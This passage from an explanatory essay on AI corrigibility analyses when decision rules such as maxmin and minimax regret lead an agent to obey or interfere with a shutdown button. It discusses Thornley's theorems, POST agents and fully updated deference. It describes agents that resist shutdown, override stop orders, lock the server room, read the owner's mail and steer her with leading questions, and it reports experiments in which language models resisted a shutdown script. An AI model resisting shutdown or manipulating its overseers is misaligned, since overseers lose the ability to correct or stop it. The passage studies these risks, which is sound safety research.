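The last row matches the choices of a Bayesian who starts at one half, because equal starting weights have the same effect here as equal probabilities. Their choices can differ before the answer arrives, so reversals can still happen. Suppose deletion has a possible gain of 9.5 and a possible harm of 1. The largest regret from asking is 0.95, so the agent asks. After a Stop, the weighted regret is 9.5/9, or about 1.06, for stopping and 1 for deleting, so the agent overrides the answer.

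### Enlarging the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider instead ask what the set of priors must look like for a maxmin agent's plans to stay consistent. Under their axioms, the agent has to update each prior separately, and its set has to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if the agent can combine any of its probabilities for the next piece of information with any of its updated probabilities afterwards and get a prior that is already in the set. The agent can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations.

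The added priors can conflict with what the agent knows. In the urn, they put the probability of red anywhere from 1/5 to 5/9, although exactly a third of the balls are red. The agent now prefers the red-or-green bet from the start, because its guaranteed chance of winning is 1/2, against 4/9 for the other bet. It no longer changes its mind, but it gives up the sensible initial choice. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and say that consistency is problematic in some settings. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) similarly finds that enlarging the set restores consistency but can increase the ambiguity an agent perceives.

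In the file store, enlarging the set from 0.2 to 0.8 adds a prior under which an owner who wants the files cleared says Stop 56 percent of the time, although the agent knows that she errs only 10 percent of the time. In case C, the guaranteed value of following her answer falls from 0.7 to −2.4. This is still better than the alternatives, so the agent asks and obeys.

If the agent starts with every prior, the enlarged set includes one under which her answers are nearly always wrong. The lowest expected value of following her is then −14.5, compared with −10 for deleting the files and −15 for stopping. The agent therefore achieves consistency by deleting the files without asking her. Minimax regret also leads it to delete them without asking.

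Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn and when, so a designer would have to anticipate when the owner might give an order. Halpern and Leung extend the condition to minimax regret with weighted priors, but observe that rectangularity often fails in practice.

### Treating orders as binding

The simplest remedy is to remove Delete from the agent's options once the owner says Stop. The agent then passes the obedience test in every case, whatever its rule, prior or updating method. It can still use any of these to decide what to do before an order arrives.

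The expected loss from a binding order depends on how often the human stops the agent by mistake and how much each mistake matters. A Bayesian agent with a prior of one half loses nothing in case C, because after a Stop it expects −1.5 from stopping and −8 from deleting. In case B, it loses an expected 1.1 each time she says Stop. That seems a small loss to accept for a reliable off switch, since the estimate of 1.1 relies on the same payoffs and prior whose errors the switch is supposed to guard against. Where stopping is dangerous, the designer might instead require a second order as confirmation, though the agent would then run a little longer when the first order was correct.

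Neth's distinction between learning and deferring also applies here, because an agent bound only by answers to its own questions can keep its freedom by not asking, as Rob does when he books the hotel. The human's orders must therefore bind the agent even when it did not ask for them. But in case B, the agent may have deleted the files before the owner notices, and an order to stop will not restore them.

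Binding orders also give the agent a stake in whether the human speaks. An agent in case B that expects to lose by obeying also expects to do better if the order never reaches it.

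## Whether the agent leaves the shutdown button alone

Non-interference, the second shutdown test, concerns what the agent does to make a shutdown order more or less likely, whereas obedience concerns what it does once the order arrives. Suppose the agent has queued the old files for deletion, and a technician draws lots each night to decide whether to test the agent's stop button. If the technician presses the button, the agent shuts down and the files survive; otherwise, the agent deletes them. The agent can lock the server room to make a press less likely, or send the technician a reminder to make one more likely.

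The lots have nothing to do with what the owner wants, so a press is no evidence for Space or for Records. (If it were evidence, it would work like an answer to Ask.)

### Thornley's theorem

In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, and its action affects nothing else. The probability is *g* if the agent leaves the button alone, and the agent can lower it to *f* or raise it to *h*. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies six premises will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome after one.

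Suppose an agent values the unpressed outcome at 10 and the pressed outcome at 0, and *f*, *g* and *h* are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Preventing the press is then worth 9, leaving the button alone 5, and causing a press 1. The proof assumes only that the agent always wants a higher chance of the outcome it prefers, so it does not depend on these numbers.

A Bayesian agent that attaches no value to the button itself can satisfy all six premises. In case C, Delete and Stop have the same expected value when the probability of Space is 2/7. The agent locks the server room if the probability is higher and sends the reminder if it is lower.

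The table lists each premise and whether an agent with a bare candidate set satisfies it. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

| Premise | What it requires | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu independence | Other options do not affect how the agent ranks two lotteries | Yes | No |
| Transitivity | If X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z | Yes | Yes, within one menu |
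| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | If designed to | If designed to |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent cares about results, not about whether it tampered | Yes, in this example | Yes, in this example |
| Indifference to shifts | Moving probability between two equally good lotteries changes nothing | No | No |
| Monotonicity | The agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of it | No | No |

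Minimax regret breaks menu independence because an unused option can change its ranking of the others, as Copy did in case B.

Maxmin breaks monotonicity when, for example, one option is worth 10 under one objective and 0 under another, and a second option is worth the reverse. Each has a lowest value of 0, so a maxmin agent prefers neither. But a fair coin toss between them is worth 5 under both objectives. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to the second option, although it does not prefer the first option to the second. Monotonicity also fails in case C, where both rules rank Delete above Stop but rank some mixture above Delete.

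These examples also violate the premise about shifts, but that matters less. Thornley uses that premise to treat two outcomes as equally good when they differ only in what the agent did to the button earlier, and both rules also treat such outcomes as equally good.

Thornley thinks that any minimally sensible agent would satisfy monotonicity. An agent that hedges between objectives deliberately violates it, so the theorem does not apply to maxmin or minimax-regret agents. These agents might still interfere with the button, and we have to calculate what they would do.

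### The probability each rule aims for

If the agent can set the probability of a press, *q*, anywhere from 0 to 1, choosing *q* is the same as choosing a mixture of Delete and Stop. Under each rule, the agent therefore wants *q* to equal the share of Stop in that rule's best mixture. In case C, where the plan is worth 10 − 25*q* under Space and −10 + 10*q* under Records, a maxmin agent wants the technician to press the button with probability 4/7, or about 57 percent. A minimax regret agent wants a probability of *D*/(*G* + *D*), where *G* is again Delete's advantage under Space and *D* its disadvantage under Records.

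| Case | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 1/21 |
| C | 4/7 | 2/7 |

In case C, if the technician would otherwise press the button 40 percent of the time, a maxmin agent sends a reminder and a minimax-regret agent locks the door. In cases A and B, a maxmin agent tries to make the press certain. Neither agent passes the non-interference test unless the original probability equals that agent's target.

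An agent with only crude ways to interfere may still leave the button alone. If it can only choose probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in case C, maxmin selects 0.5, because the lowest values are −9, −5 and −12.5 respectively. But if the agent discovers a gentler reminder that raises the probability only to 0.55, it will send the reminder, because the lowest value rises to −4.5. An agent that behaves well in early tests could therefore start interfering when it finds a more precise way to do so.

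Limited control also matters under minimax regret because the agent measures regret against the best result it could have brought about, so an action it would not take can change whether it interferes. Suppose that in case C the probability is 0.4 if the agent does nothing, and the agent can lower it to 0.1 by locking the door or raise it to 0.9 by sending the reminder. The largest regret is 7.5 for doing nothing, 8 for locking the door and 20 for sending the reminder, so the agent leaves the button alone. If the reminder could raise the probability only to 0.6, the largest regret for locking the door would fall to 5, below the 7.5 for doing nothing, and the agent would lock the door.

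These calculations assume that the deletion goes ahead automatically if nobody presses the button. Suppose instead that the agent makes a fresh choice at that point. In cases A and B, a maxmin agent would stop anyway. It passes the test because it gains nothing by interfering with the button, but it also never tidies the files.

In case C, a maxmin agent that may randomise would stop with probability 4/7, or about 57 percent, after a night without a press. That is already its ideal probability of stopping, so a possible press raises the total above the ideal. With a 10 percent chance of a press, the total is 61 percent. An agent that foresees this prefers to rule out a press altogether. The same argument applies in all three cases to a minimax-regret agent that may randomise.

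### Paying to influence the button

Thornley's second theorem explains why a useful agent is likely to care about the button. It adds the assumption of completeness, which means that the agent ranks one of any two lotteries at least as high as the other. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts, and among runs of the same length it prefers those in which it discovers more.

There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between discovering three facts on a short run and three on a long run, it must prefer four facts on a long run to three on a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, which leaves at least 30 pairs in which the agent prefers one run to the other. Maxmin satisfies the conditions of this theorem, so a maxmin agent that distinguishes good work from bad will usually rank pressed and unpressed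 outcomes differently.

Another argument that agents will resist shutdown starts from a set of candidate reward functions. As Thorstad explains, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) consider all the reward functions that lead to optimal behaviour in the states an agent visited during training, and assume the agent is equally likely to learn any of them. Suppose one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent didn't visit in training but can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. Under the new function, a sufficiently patient agent does better by staying on. If there are many such states, most of the candidates favour staying on.

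Thorstad objects that agents do learn things in training that carry over to new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. The equal probabilities are also a prior, which someone would have to justify.

In his third theorem, Thornley shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the button, and that more patient agents will make larger ones. Suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it could discover those 101 facts only by preventing a shutdown tomorrow, it would give up today's 50 to prevent the shutdown.

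The file-tidying agent would also accept a loss to change the probability of a press. If that probability is 0.9 in case C, leaving the button alone has a lowest value of −12.5. Changing the probability to 4/7 raises the lowest value to about −4.3, so a maxmin agent would accept a loss of up to 8.2 under both objectives to make the change.

A designer could train the agent to dislike tampering. The premise that the agent is indifferent to attempted manipulation would then be false. In this example, a penalty above 8.2 under every objective would be enough, but if the loss from a full disk were 150 instead of 15, the penalty would have to exceed 125. Thornley argues that nobody understands current AI systems well enough to measure how strong such an aversion is. The aversion might also be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to lock the door may still build a decoy button or persuade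 another agent to block the technician.

### Leaving different lengths unranked

Maxmin and minimax regret give every option a number, so they produce a complete ranking even when the candidate objectives disagree. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to leave some options unranked. Under POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"), the agent ranks trajectories of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

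This lack of preference is different from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long run will prefer the long run once it includes one extra deleted duplicate. An agent with what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the two runs still has no preference after that improvement. Its preferences are incomplete, so the second theorem does not apply.

Suppose the agent will delete 10 duplicates if it shuts down tonight and 100 if it runs until morning, and has a 10 percent chance of running until morning. Locking the server room would raise that chance to 90 percent, but the agent would delete one fewer duplicate in either case. An agent that maximises the expected number of duplicates deleted locks the room, since this yields 90 on average instead of 19. An agent trained as Thornley intends compares the options separately for each shutdown time, 9 with 10 for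 tonight and 99 with 100 for morning, so it doesn't lock the room.

Thornley proves that POST and other conditions together imply a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different trajectory lengths. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online account of related experiments, the theory implies that such an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

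This is weaker than non-interference, because it does not rule out interference that uses no time or other resources. If locking the door used none, the agent would have no preference either way and might lock it. Thornley observes that manipulating a button usually uses some, so opportunities to interfere without using any may be rare, but a designer would still have to look for them.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training such agents with a reward function called "discounted reward for same-length trajectories" (DReST). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend this work on reinforcement-learning agents and apply it to language models. In their grid environments, the agents collect coins and can step on a button that gives them more time.

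Thorstad describes the two scores they use. Neutrality is the entropy of the trajectory lengths, which is highest when every length is equally likely. With two lengths, it is 1 if each occurs half the time, about 0.47 if one occurs 90 percent of the time, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in the same time:

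$$\text{Usefulness}=\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\,\frac{E[C\mid L=l]}{m_l}$$

Here *C* is the number of coins, *L* is the length of the run, and *m*ₗ is the highest expected number of coins that any policy can collect in *l* steps. Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on both measures and still perform badly. Suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run at most 100. A fully neutral agent takes each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always chose the long run would collect 100. Making the long run more valuable increases the loss without limit. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion, which says that you shouldn't pay because you would be richer if you hadn't paid, whether or not you go to jail. The argument ignores the effect of not paying on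 the chance of jail, just as the neutral agent ignores the effect of the button on how long it runs.

Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know about this problem. They say their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins captures better. One can also reply that the agent has to give up much of the lost performance to pass the non-interference test. If the owner wants a longer run, she can arrange one herself. The objection is stronger when the agent's job includes keeping itself running, as with a robot that has to recharge its battery.

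POST also leaves two problems in the file store. An agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths ignores the loss of 15 in case C if that loss occurs only because the agent shuts down early. Deleting the files can also take as long as leaving them alone, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing between the two. It could use maxmin for trajectories of equal length, but Thornley's result about Neutrality+ would not apply to it, because his conditions imply that an agent maximises expected utility and a maxmin agent does not.

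### Giving shutdown orders priority

Thorstad's other main objection is that Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog has one preference unconditionally and another conditional on the order.

Thorstad adds a human request to Thornley's model and describes two ways the request could change the agent's behaviour. It may convince the agent that carrying on would be harmful. Or the agent may care about respecting human preferences, and so consider resisting after a request worse than resisting without one.

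An agent with a bare candidate set cannot respond in the first way, because an order from a fallible owner does not rule out either objective. The second way requires every candidate objective to include respect for her orders. Thorstad thinks the claim that agents won't always do what people want falls far short of showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of arguments about existential risk, but it is less reassuring about a file-tidying agent, whose owner may press the button over something minor.

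A preference for obeying commands when they come also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't prevent them. A dog that always drops things on command may still run out of earshot before the command comes. Thorstad keeps the requirement that an agent must not prevent shutdown requests, but his example shows only that the dog obeys.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* formalizes conditional preference. The human orders the robot either to shut down or to stay on, and the robot then chooses whether to shut down and what else to do. The paper requires that the robot never block a shutdown she has ordered or cause one she has not. It also requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task.

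The last requirement implies that the total utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. The paper proves that the robot can then meet the other two requirements in every task only if the shutdown part depends on the human's order. For example, the robot could get a bonus γ for complying with whatever the human says.

The bonus γ must exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. In case C, Delete is better than Stop by 25 under Space, so γ must be greater than 25. With ten such disks, it must be greater than 250. An infinite bonus would cover any number of disks, but it would make every way of complying infinitely good, so the robot could no longer distinguish doing the task well from doing it badly.

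The paper's solution is to give the shutdown order lexical priority. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the order, and considers how well they do the task only to break ties. If the owner says Stop in case C, the scores for compliance and task performance under Space are (1, −15) for stopping and (0, 10) for deleting, so the robot stops. If she tells it to stay on, it can go back to choosing the best way to do its task.

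Lexical priority works well with a candidate set. If compliance comes first under every candidate objective, the agent should obey whichever one is correct. It can therefore decide to obey without a common unit of value, a prior or a rule for combining the candidates, and it passes the obedience test in all three cases.

Learning this kind of utility from data is harder. If the training data contain the human's choices but not the orders she gave, the robot learns a fixed preference for shutting down or for staying on, depending on which is more common in the data. The paper therefore suggests building the priority into the robot and having it learn only the part about the task, but does not say how to do this.

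But the order in this model is a fixed input that the agent cannot change. "Blocking" means staying on after an order to shut down, so the model has no action for locking the server room beforehand. If we add one, the agent can expect to comply whether or not the technician presses the button. Both outcomes get the same score for compliance, so the agent chooses between them by how well they serve the task. In case C, it again aims for a probability of 4/7 under maxmin or 2/7 under minimax regret.

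The designer could put non-interference on the first level too, so that the agent always chose the action with the least effect on the probability of a press. This would make the agent nearly useless if ordinary work also affected that probability. Deleting a duplicate might make the owner slightly more likely to check on the agent and switch it off, and no amount of useful tidying could make up for that. A strict rule against killing has the same difficulty, according to the paper. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that followed the rule literally could not fetch coffee by car. The paper describes shutdown orders as easier to handle because their meaning is relatively clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. Those advantages apply to obeying an order, but much less to avoiding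 any influence on whether someone gives it.

### Experiments with language models

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2026) tested whether thirteen language models would resist shutdown, though without giving them any of these decision rules. The models solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to request each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next request would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

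An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent. Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

Thorstad thinks this is limited evidence about dangerous situations, because the task involved no serious harm and most of the models showed little resistance. He also cites a 2025 analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, in which clearer instructions on how to allow the shutdown eliminated resistance in three models. So some of the original resistance may have come from confusion about which instruction to follow.

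These experiments do not test maxmin or minimax regret, because the models had a task to complete instead of a set of possible objectives with known payoffs. A test of the rules would have to vary the probability that the button is pressed and record whether the agent tried to raise or lower it. An agent whose only goal was to finish its task would always try to lower the probability, while an agent using either rule in case C, where the deletion is already queued, would lower a high probability and raise a low one.

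## When nothing more can be learned, and when the set is wrong

In the off-switch game, an agent waits for the human because it may learn about her objective from her choice. It has this reason to wait only while it can still learn from her. Even if the candidate set never shrinks, so that the agent's uncertainty is permanent, its reason to defer may run out. The set may also not contain her objective.

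### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI with three equally probable candidate utility functions. The AI starts to act on the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first is wrong. It can now pursue a compromise between the other two, or shut down and leave the humans to pursue what they want. Suppose the compromise would achieve 50 out of 100 under each remaining function, and the humans would achieve 60 under the correct one. The AI then shuts down, because the humans know what they want and so would achieve more, even though they are less capable.

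The AI could also evade shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then achieve close to 100. An AI that defers only in order to learn therefore stops deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

The file-tidying agent has the same incentive. In case A, with even odds on Space and Records, doing what the owner says is worth 4 on average. If the agent could learn her objective for certain by reading her mail, it would average 5, so it would rather read her mail than ask if reading it lowered the payoff by less than 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide.

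Arbital argues that a designer would defeat their own purpose by making the AI believe that it can never find out which function is correct. The AI in the example shuts down because it believes that the humans' behaviour depends on the correct function. If their behaviour does depend on it, the AI can learn about the function by watching them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this argument between Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley works on assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected that "keep observing" is an action too, and that the AI should let humans veto it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also objected that the frightening examples assume an absurd prior, such as an AI that is certain humans want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure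 only about the colour. If the AI's final objective were close enough to right that people got 99.9 percent of the best achievable value, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can now state to end up far from human values. The article concludes that the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

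### If the agent learns the right objective

Defenders of assistance games argue more directly that if the true objective is in the agent's set, an agent that refuses to shut down believes shutdown would be bad by the human's own standards. Either the agent is right and the human loses nothing by its refusal, or it has made a mistake, and more capable agents should make fewer mistakes. On this view, the problem comes from priors that exclude the true objective and from commercial pressure to build agents that act effectively before they reason accurately.

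*Human Control* supports part of this reply. It gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent never stays on when a vigilant human would ask it to shut down. The agent must know the human's values and whatever else she observes, and it must control whether it shuts down. The human must never request a shutdown when carrying on would be better, a condition the owner of the file store breaks one time in ten.

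The reply is sound if the designers built a learning procedure that reaches the right answer, but many people hoped that an agent unsure of its objective would accept correction even if the designers had failed to do so. Uncertainty may still be useful for a long time before the agent has learned everything it can. Even a commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* who does not find the problem of fully updated deference compelling agrees that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is information left to gain.

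An agent whose set never shrinks doesn't learn the right objective, so it cannot use this reply. According to Arbital, an agent that expects to learn nothing more averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had one fixed utility function. If the probability of Space stays at 0.6 in case A, Delete is worth 2 and Stop is worth 0, so the agent deletes, as it would if it were certain of those values. Maxmin and minimax regret do not average, but they also give a fixed ranking if the set and the options stay the same.

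### Answers that carry no information

The owner's answers might be equally likely under Space and Records. Perhaps she clicks a button in a dialogue box without reading it and picks Delete half the time. The agent then can't learn from her answer which objective she has.

| Case | Value of Ask (Space, Records) | Largest regret of Ask | Lowest regret without asking, no randomising | Lowest regret without asking, randomising |
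|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, −5) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | (10, −0.5) | 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | (−2.5, −5) | 12.5 | 10 | 7.1 |

In case A, asking leaves a regret of 5, the same as when the agent tosses its own coin. If asking lowers the payoff at all, an agent that can randomise tosses its own coin instead. An agent that cannot randomise still asks in case A, but only because it needs her to toss the coin for it. In cases B and C, it can guarantee a lower regret by deleting the files.

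The same holds if she says Delete with some other probability *d* under both objectives. Asking then leads to Delete with probability *d*, and the agent can get the same result by randomizing itself. A Bayesian agent doesn't gain from asking either, as in the off-switch game when the human presses the switch at random. So permanent ambiguity is no reason to consult someone whose answers cannot reduce it.

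### Answers that settle the question

If the owner's answers do separate the objectives, they are a new kind of evidence, and the set is permanent only for an agent that never asks. A Bayesian agent that starts at even odds in case A and hears Delete puts the probability of Space at 0.9. Perfect information would then raise its expected payoff by only 1. The gain would be 0.12 after two Deletes and about 0.01 after three. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.2, the agent stops asking about that kind of file after at most two matching answers.

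*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in a robot that learns from orders. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. In its simulations, obedience fell as the robot learned, until the robot followed only the orders that were best for the human. The file-tidying agent would end up following about 90 percent of its owner's orders and ignoring the ones she gave by mistake. This helps her if the agent has the right model, and the paper proves that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the human never errs.

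A bare set behaves differently, because the owner's answers leave it unchanged. Suppose that in case A the agent can always ask again, reapplies minimax regret after every answer, and doesn't plan ahead. It will then keep asking about the first file forever. In a sense it defers to the owner permanently, but nothing she says has any effect.

### Other reasons to keep deferring

New questions might keep arising, as when the agent settles what to do with old copies and then comes across mail archives or scanned letters. Suppose the chance that the next file is of a new kind is 10/(10 + *n*) after *n* files. If the agent asks once about each new kind, it asks about 47 questions over the first 1,000 files and about 7 over the next 1,000. It never stops asking altogether, but it consults the owner less and less often. Its uncertainty about scanned letters also gives it no reason to obey when she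 tells it to stop deleting duplicates, a task it believes it understands.

Alternatively, the owner may have no preference about the old files until someone asks her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) observes that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a human has, not about whether she has one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values cannot be measured against each other. If he was right, there may be no true utility function for the agent to estimate. If the owner's answer creates her preference, the agent cannot learn it from her old mail, so it has a lasting reason to ask about anything she has not yet considered.

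But an agent that helps create a preference can also influence it. In case A, an owner who comes to want the files gone gets 10 from the agent's work, and one who comes to want them kept gets 0. If a neutral question leads to Delete half the time, asking it is worth 5 on average. A leading question that produces Delete 90 percent of the time is worth 9 on average, so an agent that counts value under whatever objective the owner ends up with prefers the leading question. The agent might also predict the answer she would give and act on the prediction. To prevent that, the designer would have to make her act of deciding matter in its own right.

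This comes close to basing deference on authority, so that the agent stops because she told it to, whatever it knows. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already aims at the human's utility, and offers a construction for making an agent accept updates and shut down on request, whatever its goal is. The construction relies on the original goal to ensure that the human is well enough informed to make the request and that shutdown does no harm.

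*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a working off switch in similar terms. The switch works in a given state if the agent ends up off after waiting for the human and then receiving an order to turn off. This definition does not involve what the human wants, so it applies just as well to an agent that has finished learning. *The Veto Variable* adds that Thornley's proposal for POST agents does not require uncertainty about objectives either.

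An agent that defers to its owner because the owner has authority will follow mistaken orders too. But the owner can stop it when it is sure it knows better, including when it is wrong.

### An objective missing from the set

So far, the owner's objective has always been in the candidate set. Now suppose that in case B the files are under a legal hold, a duty to preserve documents that a lawsuit may need. Under this objective, called Hold, deleting the files costs her 1,000 and stopping costs nothing. The table gives the regret of each option when questions are free and her error rate is 0.1.

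| Option | Space | Records | Hold | Largest regret, Hold left out | Largest regret, Hold included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ask | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Stop | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If an agent uses minimax regret, cannot randomise and doesn't know about the hold, it deletes the files without asking. It follows its rule correctly, but its guarantee of a regret of at most 1 is wrong by a factor of a thousand. An agent with Hold in its set stops without asking, because there is a one-in-ten chance that she would say Delete by mistake and lose 1,000. That is an expected loss of 100, more than the 20 it could lose by stopping. If it can randomise, it asks about 17 percent of the time and otherwise stops.

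Leaving out an objective is less dangerous if another candidate recommends the same action. An order to stop makes Records more probable, and an agent that becomes convinced of Records keeps the files, which is also the right action under Hold. But the agent may need more than one order to be convinced. In case B, a Bayesian agent that starts at even odds overrides the first Stop, and under Hold the owner then loses 1,000.

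The agent's error is harder to correct if all its candidates agree. Suppose a duplicate is also under legal hold, and deleting it is worth 3 under both Space and Records. If the owner tells the agent to keep it, her order is a mistake under both objectives, and under each she would make that mistake with probability 0.1. The odds between them don't change, so she could repeat the order a hundred times without persuading the agent. Milli and colleagues state more generally that a robot that acts on its estimate of the human's preferences will not follow even her first order if that order is not the best choice under any candidate.

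### Early work on wrong models

Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which a human's preferences were weights on features of each action, and some robots had the wrong list of features. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it's far better to include too many features than too few.

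They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often it would have done what the human said if it had acted on its own inference from a first order. If the rate is well below 100 percent, its model is probably wrong, so it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than without the test, and robots with a correct list of features did as well as without it.

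*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can pass this test and still fail. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early name for assistance games.) Suppose the file-tidying agent's software records "archive" and "delete" as the same action. The agent could perfectly predict its owner's orders to archive every file during the trial, then delete everything when the trial ends.

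In Carey's main example, a program may have a sign error. One action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. One program in ten has the error, so its candidate values for the risky action are 2 and 54, and it chooses that action whatever she says. In 5 percent of cases she therefore loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the average is negative however she behaves.

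An off switch does not help if the faulty program controls whether the switch is obeyed. If separate code forces shutdown, she can recommend the safe action and switch off any program that does not take it. This policy averages 0.9. The loss returns if the faulty program can avoid situations in which the switch works.

Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume a correct reward model and prior, but a shutdown button is meant for cases where something has gone wrong. An agent that is corrigible only because of its uncertainty would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning exactly about that much uncertainty is intractable. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, so the problem of non-interference returns.

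### How much error reward learning tolerates

A mistake in the model of human behaviour can also exclude the true objective, though some mistakes are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds of error, while one that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. For instance, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong value of β still ranks policies correctly, because the error changes only the scale of the rewards. However, the change of scale can alter a choice made by minimax regret.

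Other mistakes are unsafe however small they are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where two functions at a distance of 0.5 are nearly unrelated. They prove that if a learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong environment dynamics, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible.

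The trash example shows how this can happen. The true γ is 0.9, and a learner with the right β infers from the owner's choices that the trash route is better by 0.5. A learner that wrongly assumes a γ of 0.8 could explain this difference with rewards of 4 for deleting at once, 9 for moving the file to the trash and −5.625 for emptying it, since 9 − 0.8 × 5.625 = 4.5. With these rewards and the true γ, the trash route is worth only 3.94, so the agent deletes the file at once. A smaller error in γ can also reverse the agent's choice if the learned rewards are larger. With an assumed γ of 0.89, the penalty for emptying the trash would have to be more than 50.

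The example also suggests a remedy, which is to limit the size of the rewards. If the designer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, an assumed γ between 0.85 and 0.95 cannot reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true one. For example, a limit of 10 would exclude the legal hold.

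They also prove that small errors in observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Suppose Delete is better by 0.01 for one owner and worse by 0.01 for another. If β is 1, the first owner chooses it 50.25 percent of the time and the second 49.75 percent, so a learner whose observations are off by half a percentage point may mistake one for the other. The distance measure ignores scale, so it treats these owners as complete opposites. But neither would much mind the wrong choice, so this part of the result may be less serious in practice than it sounds.

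*Human irrationality* (2021) reports experiments, in random decision problems and a driving task, that compare learners given the correct model of a simulated human's irrationality with learners that always assume Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one grid, a short-sighted human walked to a nearby reward because she could not see a distant one, and the Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

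### How wide to make the set

These results favour a wide set, but widening the set makes an agent less useful. In case B, when questions are free and the agent does not randomise, its choice under minimax regret depends on the largest loss deletion could cause under any candidate.

| Owner's error rate | Delete without asking | Ask | Stop without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Loss below 2 | 2 to 200 | Above 200 |
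| 1% | Loss below 0.2 | 0.2 to 2,000 | Above 2,000 |

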